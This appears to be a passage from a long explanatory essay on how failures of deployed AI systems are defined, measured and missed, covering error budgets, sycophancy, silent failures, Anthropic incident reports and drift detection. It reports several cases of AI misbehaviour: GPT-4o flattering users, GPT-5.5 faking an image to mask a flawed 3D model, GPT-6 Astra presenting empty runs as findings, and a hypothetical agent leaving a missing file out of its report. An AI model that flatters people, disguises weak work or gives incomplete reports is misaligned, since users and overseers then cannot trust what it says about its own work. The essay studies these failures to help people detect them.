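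A limit for each group prevents this, but it is harder to apply. Someone has to choose the groups, and failures in a group nobody thought of will stay hidden. Success rates for small groups also vary widely by chance. If a group has only 40 relevant conversations a month, a single missed warning puts it at 97.5%, below the standard. At least one miss would occur in about 55% of months even if the assistant's true success rate for the group were 98%, so an agency that reacted to every such month would often be reacting to random variation.

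Taken to its limit, the idea of a group standard leads to one standard per user, and Zhao thinks this is the right way to look at reliability. Two people can use the same program and run into failures at different rates because they ask for different things. In simplified form, the probability that a user's next request ends in failure is

Σ P(x) F(x),

where P(x) is the share of that user's requests that are of type x, F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all the types of request. Users with different habits have a different P. Users with different requirements also have a different F, because an answer that satisfies one of them may fail another. A language model can answer the same request well on one day and badly on the next, so F would really be a probability too.

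The formula also shows why the number of known weaknesses is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. For the same reason, a benchmark of hard travel questions can reveal many weaknesses in an assistant without showing how many customers will encounter them.

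### Service-level objectives and error budgets

People who run large websites developed a similar method. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter on how the company manages its online services, starts with a *service-level indicator*, a measurement of some aspect of the service. A *service-level objective* is a target for that measurement. A *service-level agreement* is a contract with users that attaches consequences, such as a refund, to missing the target. In an example from a Google white paper, the agreement requires 99% and the internal objective is 99.5%, which gives the operators room to fix a problem before they break the agreement.

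Google advises teams to start from what users care about rather than what is easy to measure. A server may respond quickly while a slow script on the web page keeps the user waiting, so measuring only the server would miss the problem. Google also warns against relying on averages. In the chapter's example, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds but 5% of requests take 20 times as long, and the average hides changes in these slow requests during the day. Google recommends setting targets for the slowest requests. Where users have different needs, it suggests separate objectives for each class of user, much like the group limits for the travel assistant.

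No service always meets its objective, and trying to make it do so would be expensive and slow down improvements. Operators therefore set an *error budget*, the rate at which the service may miss its objective, and use how much of it remains to help decide when to release changes. For the travel assistant, a 98% standard over 10,000 relevant conversations a month allows 200 missed warnings. After 196 misses, only four remain, so it would be a bad time to try a new prompt.

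*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) adapts the idea to language models as a "failure budget", the largest acceptable weighted number of failures per 1,000 requests. Each use of a model gets its own budget, because a credit decision and an internal search can't sensibly share one even if the same model handles both. The paper sets a limit of 5 per 1,000 for customer-facing uses such as service chatbots.

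Whether the travel assistant stays within that limit depends on which conversations the agency includes when it calculates the rate. If each missed warning has a weight of 1, 196 misses in the 10,000 conversations that needed a warning come to 19.6 per 1,000, nearly four times the limit. If the agency instead divides by all 50,000 conversations that month, the result is 3.9 per 1,000, which is within the limit. The first figure is closer to what a traveller who needs a visa would want to know.

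Service-level objectives work best for things a machine can measure, such as response time. In its chapter on these objectives, Google says that correctness matters for every system, but that it often depends on the data and so is usually not the responsibility of the engineers who keep the service running. For a language model, however, correctness is the main difficulty. Google also acknowledges that it is hard to specify "user delight" with an objective.

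Google found that users adapt to the service they actually get, whatever the published target. Its internal service Chubby was so reliably available that other teams came to depend on it too much, so Google began deliberately taking it offline from time to time. Similarly, after a year of correct visa warnings from the assistant, the travel agency's customers may stop checking the rules themselves. Each missed warning would then do more damage than it did at the start, so the agency would need to hold the assistant to a stricter standard.

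### Whose standard counts?

The count of 196 missed warnings depends on what the agency accepts as a warning. Suppose that in 80 of those conversations the assistant told the customer to "check entry rules before you travel", without saying that this customer needed a visa. If the agency decides that general advice is enough, misses fall to 116 and the success rate rises to 98.8%, although no customer has received a different answer. If the agency instead keeps the original definition and raises the required success rate to 99%, an assistant that passed last month now fails.

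Nowlan and Heap saw that airlines counted engine failures differently. When mechanics found loose turbine blades and removed the engine, one airline might record a failure, while another might call the removal "precautionary" or "scheduled" and not count it as a failure. Comparing the two airlines' failure rates would have been worthless without knowing how each one counted.

People can also disagree because they see different parts of the same event. In another of Nowlan and Heap's examples, erratic instrument readings lead a crew to shut down an engine in flight. The passengers notice nothing, the crew reports an engine failure, and the mechanic finds that the engine was fine and the instruments were faulty. To recognise a failure, an observer must be able to see it and have a standard to judge it by. The travel assistant's customers can see every answer but often don't know the visa rules,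 and the agency's staff, who do know them, don't see most of the answers.

The parties also want different things. The customer and the agency both want a trip that works, but the agency also wants bookings, and a long list of warnings may put people off. The company that trained the model may reply that the model can state the visa rules correctly and that the agency should have asked for warnings in its prompt. Airlines and manufacturers have long had the same argument. The assistant's mistakes can also affect people who never use it, such as the rescuers who have to fetch a customer from a closed mountain road.

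Even users of the same product have different standards for what counts as failure. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT every week.

For each function, the agency should give the most weight to whoever bears the consequences of its loss, so no one party's standard will always apply. Customers are the best judges of whether an itinerary suits them, so the agency should use their verdict there. Their interests should also determine how many missed entry warnings are tolerable, but someone who knows the rules has to check for them. The limit on dangerous suggestions must also protect rescuers and others who never agreed to any risk, and the agency shouldn't be able to relax it because customers enjoy adventurous itineraries. Someone has to represent these outsiders when the agency writes the list.

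The rule won't end every dispute, but anyone who publishes a failure rate should at least say whose standard it reflects. Zhao similarly asks that anyone making a claim about reliability state whose requirements it covers, under which conditions and with what uncertainty.

### When users approve of what harms them

A serious objection to defining failure by what users care about is that people sometimes like what is bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example from April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. OpenAI acknowledged that it could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

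The problem began in training. OpenAI refines a model by having it write responses, rating them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

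The checks before launch gave conflicting results. The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good figures despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

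OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

If users' ratings had been the only standard, OpenAI would have had good reason to call the update an improvement. Training had pushed the model towards whatever earned approval, so the problem went beyond a few mistaken ratings. A mechanic's approval of a turbine blade is decent evidence about the blade, because the blade's condition doesn't depend on the mechanic's opinion. But a language model trained on its users' opinions can learn to win their approval without serving them any better, which makes their approval weaker evidence.

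The travel assistant could go wrong in the same way. Customers may well press thumbs-down when the assistant tells them that they need a visa and that it is too late to get one, but they will probably press thumbs-up for a cheerful itinerary that doesn't mention visas. If the agency trained the assistant on these ratings, the assistant might stop warning customers about visas.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but that didn't help because no launch test checked for it, so the incident doesn't show that written specifications are safer. Not all users approved, either. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching over the weekend when it recognised the problem. OpenAI's account gives no figures for the earlier trial, so it is hard to say how many users approved.

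One reply to the objection is to judge a system by its outcomes. Nowlan and Heap judged a condition by its consequences and never equated failure with displeasure. A customer who rates an itinerary a minute after reading it doesn't know the consequences yet, so the agency could instead find out whether the customer was able to board the plane. After concluding that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, OpenAI moved partly in this direction by promising to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

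However, outcomes have many causes and are known late. A customer may miss a flight because of traffic rather than bad advice, and an assistant that is failing today will have misled many more people by the time the results come in. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period may not reveal the failure either, because someone who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot may be just as pleased with it after a year.

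Another reply relies on considered judgement, meaning what users would say if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. The agency could show a sample of customers their old conversations next to the visa rules and ask whether the assistant had served them well. Where the facts are technical, an expert can stand in for the user. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an example of why that can matter, taken from the Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 real freelance projects. Human graders decide whether a paying client would accept the work. On an architecture project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its actual 3D model remained flawed. A client who looked only at the picture might have been delighted, but anyone who inspected the 3D model could find the flaws.

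This reply gives power to whoever decides which facts are relevant and what a sensible user would think of them. Experts can also be right without being able to explain why, as OpenAI's testers were. The company has since committed to blocking launches based on such judgements, even when its user trials look good. That should catch more problems, but experts will probably also delay some launches purely because of their own taste.

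According to these replies, failure still depends on users' interests, but users' approval is not enough to measure it. The replies don't resolve the case where some people, fully informed and after long reflection, still want a chatbot that flatters them. A developer that refuses is applying its own standard to them. It may be right to do so, particularly if the flattery leads them to harm others, but it should then admit that the standard is its own.

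### An employer's standard

The research group Epoch AI avoided some of these difficulties by testing models on its own work, where it is the user and its staff have the expertise to judge the results. The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) include designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch graded the output for each task against a list of what it would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

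The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. Checking only whether the report contained findings would not have caught this mistake.

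Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports Epoch's November 2026 results for newer models. None of six models met the employee standard on any task, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. The two are roughly level on that index, but on Epoch's work tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher. An organisation choosing between them on benchmark results alone would have missed this difference.

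These results cover a few tasks from one demanding employer, so we can't tell from them how often the same models would fail elsewhere. Epoch's figures also depend on the standard it sets. When Hong used the standard expected of a contractor instead of an employee, two Claude models met it on one task, analysing a data centre. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the earlier test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

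## Why do failures of deployed models go unnoticed?

Epoch's staff found the flaws in GPT-6 Astra's work because they graded the results by hand and knew what good ones looked like. Few deployed systems get that much attention. If a travel agency's assistant holds 50,000 conversations a month, its staff won't read most of them, so the agency depends on automatic checks and complaints.

Silent failures are common among publicly reported incidents. *Evaluation Blindness* examined 36 incidents documented in court papers, regulatory filings, company reports and the press. It classed 19 (53%) as silent, meaning no alert fired and somebody found the problem through an audit, a review or a complaint. Only one person assigned these labels. Incidents that reach a court or a regulator are also usually severe, so the share among everyday failures may be quite different.

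### Outputs that look right

When a trained model goes wrong, it usually keeps producing output in the expected form, whereas a conventional program often stops or produces something that the next program can't read. A spam filter labels every message as spam or genuine, even one unlike anything in its training data, and a language model writes fluent sentences whether or not they are true. Software that checks only the form of an output will therefore accept wrong answers.

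People can also miss a model's errors when its output looks right. *Evaluation Blindness* gives the example of a New York lawyer whose 2023 brief contained six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The citations had the usual format, so no one could have caught the error by rereading the brief without looking up the cases.

Testing what an output does is stronger than checking its form, but it covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) asked seven coding agents to write secure code or repair known security flaws. The researchers checked that the code was valid and passed the available tests. They then ran a security scanner and a formula that estimates how easily an attacker could exploit the code, and reviewed by hand whatever these flagged. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the code passed the ordinary tests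 but still contained a security flaw.

In one task, the original program built a system command from text supplied by a user, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests still passed because they used only harmless text. Across the 170 failures, the agent left out a necessary protection in 48.2%, introduced a new flaw in 30.6% and added a protection that was too weak in 21.2%.

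In some of these systems, one copy of the model acted as a reviewer. The reviewers stopped none of the 170 flaws, partly because the count excludes any flaw that a reviewer caught and corrected. All seven agents also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on benchmark tasks, so the 16.5% rate is weak evidence about the coding agents that companies use today. Better models should leave fewer such flaws, but a test with only harmless inputs will miss the ones that remain.

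When the output of one step feeds the next, a wrong result can look more convincing at the end than it did at the start. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that confused a client with a near-duplicate in its records. Later steps fetched the wrong client's profile and applied the risk rules to it correctly. Every step passed its own checks, and the final assessment was coherent. Odd patterns in the decisions revealed the mistake only after several days.

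### Gray failure

Engineers who run cloud services call a similar problem *gray failure*, a term that *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) takes from a 2017 paper by Huang and colleagues. In a gray failure, a component works badly for the applications that use it while the failure detector reports that it is healthy. For example, a detector might send a server a short message every second and count the server as healthy if it replies. If the server replies but loses one in ten uploaded files, the detector will count it as healthy for as long as the problem lasts.

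*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) reports a failure in a gateway, a program that passes requests from an application to several companies' language models. Under heavy load, two processes sometimes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn and saved the result, so the second save erased the turn the first process had added. The model then answered from an incomplete history. Every request still returned the web's standard code for success, and response times and error rates looked normal.

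Pandey and Singh noticed the failure only because they were running a benchmark of how consistent a model stays over a long conversation, and its scores fell when many sessions ran at the same time. In an ordinary product, the chatbot would have seemed slightly more forgetful than usual. They conclude that the most severe failures in gateways are silent. Their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, which is too few to support a general ranking, but it does show that a gateway can return a success code even when it has failed.

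Operators watch response times and error codes because a machine can record them for every request at almost no cost. To find out whether an answer was right, they need a label, and they usually have to pay someone to provide it. A system can even keep response times and error rates low by doing its job less well. In another of Pandey's cases, a system had to reach each decision within 100 to 150 milliseconds. When traffic was heavy, it met the limit by skipping some of the data and switching to a simpler model, which made its decisions worse.

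In a similar case, a system looked up customer profiles from a service that had begun to time out. It filled the gaps with saved or default values, which had the right format but lacked important fields. It then approved some requests it should have refused and logged no failures. Filling the gaps was a sensible way to keep the system available, but it removed the error message that would have alerted somebody to the missing data.

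*Evaluation Blindness* separates failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known but missing check would have caught. Three of its classes of failure belong mostly to the second group: drift in a model's outputs, faulty connections between a model and other software, and flawed evaluation. The lost conversation turns also belong there, because the gateway could have compared the number of turns it received with the number it saved. Similarly, none of OpenAI's launch tests for the flattering version of GPT-4o measured sycophancy.

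### Averages that stay level

An overall success rate can hide the fact that a system hardly works for a small group, such as the travellers who held refugee documents. It can also hide a change that affects everyone, if the loss appears only when the outputs are considered together.

Pandey describes a recommendation system that began to show users the same sort of content repeatedly. Its accuracy measures stayed within their normal range because they scored each recommendation separately or averaged the scores across users. The tenth video on a subject may be as relevant as the first, but by then the user may be bored. Users clicked at the same rate as before but abandoned their sessions sooner. The team took one to two weeks to detect the problem, then confirmed it by measuring how varied the recommendations were.

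Pandey reports no measurements from that system, and illustrates it with a simulation of five weeks with 100 outputs each. The outputs came from 20 categories in the first two weeks, eight in the next two and three in the last. Accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 because Pandey held it there, though *Evaluation Blindness* cites these numbers as empirical data. The simulation shows that variety can fall while accuracy stays level, but not how often this happens.

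It also shows how a measure of variety can fail. One of Pandey's measures is normalised entropy, which describes how evenly outputs are spread over the categories:

H = −(1 / log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of outputs in category k and K is the number of categories. H is 1 when all the categories are equally common. It was 0.965 in the first week and 0.973 in the fourth, although 12 of the 20 categories had disappeared by then. The reported values fit a calculation in which K counts only the categories still in use, so that eight equally common categories score as high as 20. Had K stayed at 20, the score for eight categories could not have exceeded about 0.69. A simple count of the categories would have exposed the change in the third week.

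### Two incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic has published accounts of two periods when users noticed that its Claude models had got worse before its own tests detected the decline. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three bugs in the systems that run the models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes in March and April 2026 to its coding agent, Claude Code, and related products.

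| What went wrong | Began | First fix or reversal | Days | What users met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation |
| A server setting corrupted the output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code |
| New code exposed a compiler bug | 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 | Answers whose quality varied from one request to the next |
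| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | An agent that seemed less intelligent |
| The agent lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| An instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Worse code |

The first bug of 2025 sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it shared work among its servers, which increased the number of misdirected requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

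The compiler bug had been dormant, in Laprie's sense, because a workaround for another problem was suppressing it without anyone knowing. Anthropic added the workaround in December 2024, after noticing that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next word when generating text. In August 2025 it removed the workaround, believing that new code had fixed the cause. This exposed the compiler bug, which was in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The bug's effects depended on irrelevant details, such as whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

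Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change to the servers. The three bugs affected different models and platforms at different rates, and many users had no trouble at all, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

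Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the scores were noisy. Some arithmetic shows how hard the first bug would have been to find in an average. Suppose that Sonnet 4 normally succeeded on 90% of requests and that misdirected requests succeeded only 70% of the time. (Anthropic did not publish such rates.) With 0.8% of requests misdirected, the overall success rate would fall by

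0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points.

If Anthropic had graded 1,000 random requests, chance would typically have moved the measured rate by about one percentage point, so a drop of 0.16 points would have been too small to detect. With 16% of requests misdirected, the drop would have been 3.2 points, which would probably have been detectable in the same sample. A benchmark that bypassed the faulty routing would not have detected either drop.

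Some users could notice the problem much more easily, because once the system had sent a request to the wrong server, it was likely to send the follow-up messages there too. In such a conversation, the success rate in this example would have fallen by the full 20 points. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

The Claude Code incident began when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because the agent sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Its tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged this a good trade. Users disagreed, so Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people stayed with the default and it eventually restored the old one. The software had worked as designed throughout, and the tests had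 detected the decline in intelligence, but they couldn't measure how much users would mind it.

The second change was meant to make resuming a session cheaper. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again on every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons.

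This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later had its models review the faulty code along with the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

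In the third change, Anthropic told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. When Anthropic investigated the complaints, it removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

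Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Again, several changes that affected different people at different times looked like one vague decline in quality. The company says user feedback and reproducible examples posted by users enabled it to find the causes. After the 2025 bugs, it had promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. The 2026 problems were in the products built around the model and did not affect the API that other developers use to access Claude.

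### Errors that become plausible text

A language model can make an error harder to notice by describing it as something else. Wu calls this "fail-plausible" and documents it in a personal assistant that combines several language models with about 40 scheduled jobs. One job read about 290 notes every night and sent the user a summary of interesting developments.

One night, a malformed character in a note cut short a request to a language model, and the request returned an error message. The program should have logged the message, but it printed it to the same place as its results. The next step collected the results and stored the error as a finding. A second language model, asked to look for themes in the findings, wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The user received this analysis as part of the normal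 summary.

No test failed and no alarm went off. The first model's error message was accurate, and the second model processed it as it would any other text. The most important of the several protections Wu added was a short addition to one command, which sent error messages to the log instead of the results.

Another error reached the user as advice. The system stored an automatic alert in the chat history as though the assistant had written it. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it was following up on the alert and told the user to change a computer security setting. Wu documents only four incidents of this type, all in one system, so they show that it can happen but not how often. This type of failure doesn't always require a model. After a call to a language model failed, the assistant assembled leftover headings into what looked like a weekly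 review and recorded that the model had written it.

A problem can also go unnoticed because an agent leaves it out of its report. People who delegate work often read the report rather than check every step. Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up sales from four regional files, and one file is missing. If the agent reports the total for three regions without mentioning the fourth, the figure looks complete. The manager would have to open the files to discover the problem, which is work the agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

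### Who notices first?

Wu's study also recorded how long failures went unnoticed and who found them. It covers 22 incidents in the same assistant between 9 April and 2 June 2026. In each one, the system failed while every automatic indicator remained normal. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

The 13-hour failure began when the agent saved notes under a file name that had a special meaning to the software. As long as the file contained text, the software instructed the model to answer with a code word if nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code word from outgoing messages. The user's messages therefore got no reply, although every component worked as designed.

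The 60-day failure happened because the computer's security rules blocked a backup system from writing to an external disk. The operators spent weeks testing explanations. The same rules had silently blocked their diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. In another incident, 67 of the automatic checks had run no code for months and passed every time. The mistake was discovered only when somebody deliberately broke something that a new check should have caught.

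A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the silent failures, typically by noticing that a summary was shallow or had not arrived. By the end of the study the system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks of its configuration and behaviour, which Wu calls governance checks. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to look at the output as a user would.

One person and Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, ran this system and classified its incidents, with no independent check. Claude also helped write the incident reports and the paper. The study left out failures that the automatic tests caught at once, so it can't show how useful those tests were overall. It also left out failures that nobody had yet noticed, which means the ones that went unnoticed longest may be missing. Wu acknowledges that the operator may have been unusually attentive, so the 70% figure might not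 hold elsewhere.

The operators also reviewed 15 incidents to see whether their governance checks could have prevented them. They found that the checks could not have prevented any, though in two cases the checks could have given a partial warning. In 12 cases, the failure involved something that no check had covered. The operators judged that checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 incidents (87%) from recurring.

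The near-zero prevention rate was almost inevitable, because an incident entered the study only if the automatic indicators had stayed normal. The 87% is the operators' rating of their own repairs. Still, the pattern is believable, because a check written after a failure targets something its author now knows can happen. Wu also had a language model review the previous day's output, an approach that can look for problems nobody has listed. It found real faults but had bugs of its own, and once wrongly reported that text had been cut off.

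In an older example from aircraft maintenance, Nowlan and Heap describe a fleet of Boeing 747s that flew 51,400 hours in the first ten months of 1975. Flight crews originated 66.1% of the failure reports made while the aircraft were away from the maintenance base. The rest included potential failures that mechanics found and other failures that a crew would not normally notice. In both settings, the people using the system supplied about two thirds of the reports. An operator who makes it hard for users to report problems, or dismisses their reports as noise, may therefore lose a major source of information.

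Although 66.1% is close to 70%, an operator can't use the comparison to estimate what share of a model's failures its users will report. The 747 figure covers failures of every kind, including those that instruments or warning lights made obvious, but excludes whatever mechanics found at the maintenance base. Wu counted only failures that automatic checks had missed. Flight crews are also trained to notice faults and required to record them, while most chatbot users have no such training or duty.

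Users also miss some failures, however willing they are to complain. Programmers could see that Claude Code was repeating itself, but a traveller who isn't warned that they need a visa has nothing to report until the airline refuses to let them board. Airlines had the same problem with hidden functions such as fire detection, and they sent mechanics to test for failures the crew could not see.

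## Can unlabelled data show that a model is failing?

The operator of a trained model often doesn't know what the right output would have been, so many monitors use only the model's inputs and outputs. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and note that operators without labels use changes in the data as a stand-in for performance.

Unlabelled data can show that something has changed, and sometimes that a model is handling cases its training didn't settle. But it can't show that the model's answers have become wrong unless the operator assumes something about how the world has changed.

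### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift can alter the inputs x and their correct answers y in three ways.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer, P(y | x), stays the same. The Portuguese messages from the email company's Brazilian office are an example, as long as what counts as spam has not changed.

In *label shift*, the frequency of each answer, P(y), changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. If spammers get the company's address list, spam may rise from 10% to 50% of the mail, while spam and legitimate mail each look the same as before.

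In *concept shift*, P(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Suppose staff have always marked a hotel chain's newsletter as spam, and then their company starts organising conferences. The newsletter hasn't changed, but now the staff want it.

Real events often combine these. The Brazilian office, for example, may bring a new language, more spam and new opinions about what is useful. The terms also vary, and Naveed and colleagues use "label drift" to mean a change in the model's predictions rather than in the correct answers. An operator can observe the predictions but usually not the correct answers.

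### How a two-sample test works

A *two-sample test* measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. One version trains a classifier to tell old data from new. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure, taken from a 2017 paper by Lopez-Paz and Oquab.

For the email filter, the company mixes last year's messages with this week's and labels each one "old" or "new" by its arrival date, so nobody has to label them by hand. It trains a second classifier on part of the mixture to predict which messages are new, then tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than guessing.

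Suppose the company holds back 200 messages for the test, half of them old. Guessing would get about 100 right, typically give or take 7, since √(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7.1. If the company accepts false alarms in 10% of tests where nothing has changed (a significance level of 10%), it should raise the alarm when the classifier gets 110 or more right. Guessing would produce a score of 125 or more only about three times in 10,000.

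Other tests compare summaries of the data, such as the deployed model's output probabilities. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) reports that earlier researchers used such a test to detect several artificial changes to images, including crops and rotations, from about 200 examples. Summaries make the comparison easier, but a test can't detect a change that leaves its summary the same.

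### Why a shift alarm is not a failure alarm

Whether a covariate shift does harm depends on where the model makes its mistakes. If e(x) is the model's error rate on inputs of type x, and P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of that type in the old and new data, the change in risk is

R_new − R_old = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] e(x).

The risk rises only if the new data contains more of the inputs on which the model does badly. Suppose a quarter of the company's mail is now in Portuguese, and the filter gets 3% of the other mail wrong. If it gets 39% of the Portuguese mail wrong, its risk climbs to

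0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 39% = 12%.

If the filter gets 3% of the Portuguese mail wrong, its risk stays at 3%. The classifier that separates old mail from new would score the same whatever the filter's error rate on Portuguese mail, because it learns to recognise Portuguese and uses no information about the filter's mistakes.

With enough data, a two-sample test can also detect differences that nobody cares about, such as a new legal notice at the foot of every message. An operator wants to limit alarms whenever performance is still acceptable, but the significance level limits them only when the data hasn't changed at all. A test at the 10% level can therefore raise an alarm every week while performance is acceptable.

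*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an alarm that does not identify its cause. A website uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and one of the model's inputs is the number of pages each customer visits. An alarm goes off because visits by younger users have dropped. If a marketing campaign has temporarily brought in more older shoppers, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, they need to retrain the model. If a change in the data format has made the visit counts wrong, they should repair the software that supplies the counts. The alarm would be the same in all three cases, so the engineers need other records, such as error logs and the dates of marketing campaigns, to tell them apart.

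Leest and colleagues also cite practitioners' complaints that two-sample tests produce too many alarms. Engineers who have investigated a dozen harmless shifts may not look closely at the next one.

### Two worlds with the same data

Some failures can't be reliably detected from unlabelled data, whatever statistical method is used. Suppose two possible worlds produce exactly the same inputs but have different correct answers, so that a model performs acceptably in one and fails in the other. The model's outputs depend only on its inputs, so they are also the same in both worlds. A monitor that receives only inputs and outputs must therefore raise the alarm equally often in each. If a company limits false alarms to 10% in the first world, the monitor will catch the failure in the second at most 10% of the time, however much unlabelled data the company collects.

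Concept shift is the simplest case. If a country introduces a visa requirement overnight, customers may send the travel assistant the same questions as before and receive the same answers, which are now wrong.

The argument also applies when the inputs have visibly changed. Imagine a crude email filter that discards every message containing a link, and a monitor that records only whether each message has a link and what the filter did with it. Last month, 180 of 1,000 messages had links. This month, 500 do. Covariate shift and label shift could each explain the increase:

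| Per 1,000 messages | Last month | This month, if covariate shift | This month, if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a link, so discarded | 180 | 500 | 500 |
| Genuine mail among these | 90 | 250 | 50 |
| Without a link, so delivered | 820 | 500 | 500 |
| Spam among these | 10 | 6 | 50 |
| Error rate | 10% | 25.6% | 10% |

In the covariate-shift column, links have become more common but half the messages that contain them are still genuine, so the filter discards far more genuine mail. In the label-shift column, spam has risen to half the mail, but 90% of spam and 10% of genuine mail contain links, as before, so the filter's error rate is unchanged. In both cases, the monitor records 500 discarded and 500 delivered messages.

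Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Someone who knew everything about the old data and the exact distribution of the new inputs could still determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only by assuming enough about the shift to fix the new relation between inputs and answers. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. In examples like this one, a method that is right under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift, and the unlabelled data cannot show which shift is happening.

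Making an assumption gets around the limit. If an operator is willing to assume covariate shift, it can reuse its old labelled examples and give more weight to those that have become common:

R_new = E_old[w(x) ℓ(h(x), y)], where w(x) = Q(x) / P(x).

Applying this to last month's mail gives the 25.6% in the table. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly rely on this assumption. They also need the old data to include every type of input that occurs in the new data. If last year's mail contained nothing in Portuguese, the company has no old Portuguese examples to weight more heavily.

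### Disagreement between plausible models

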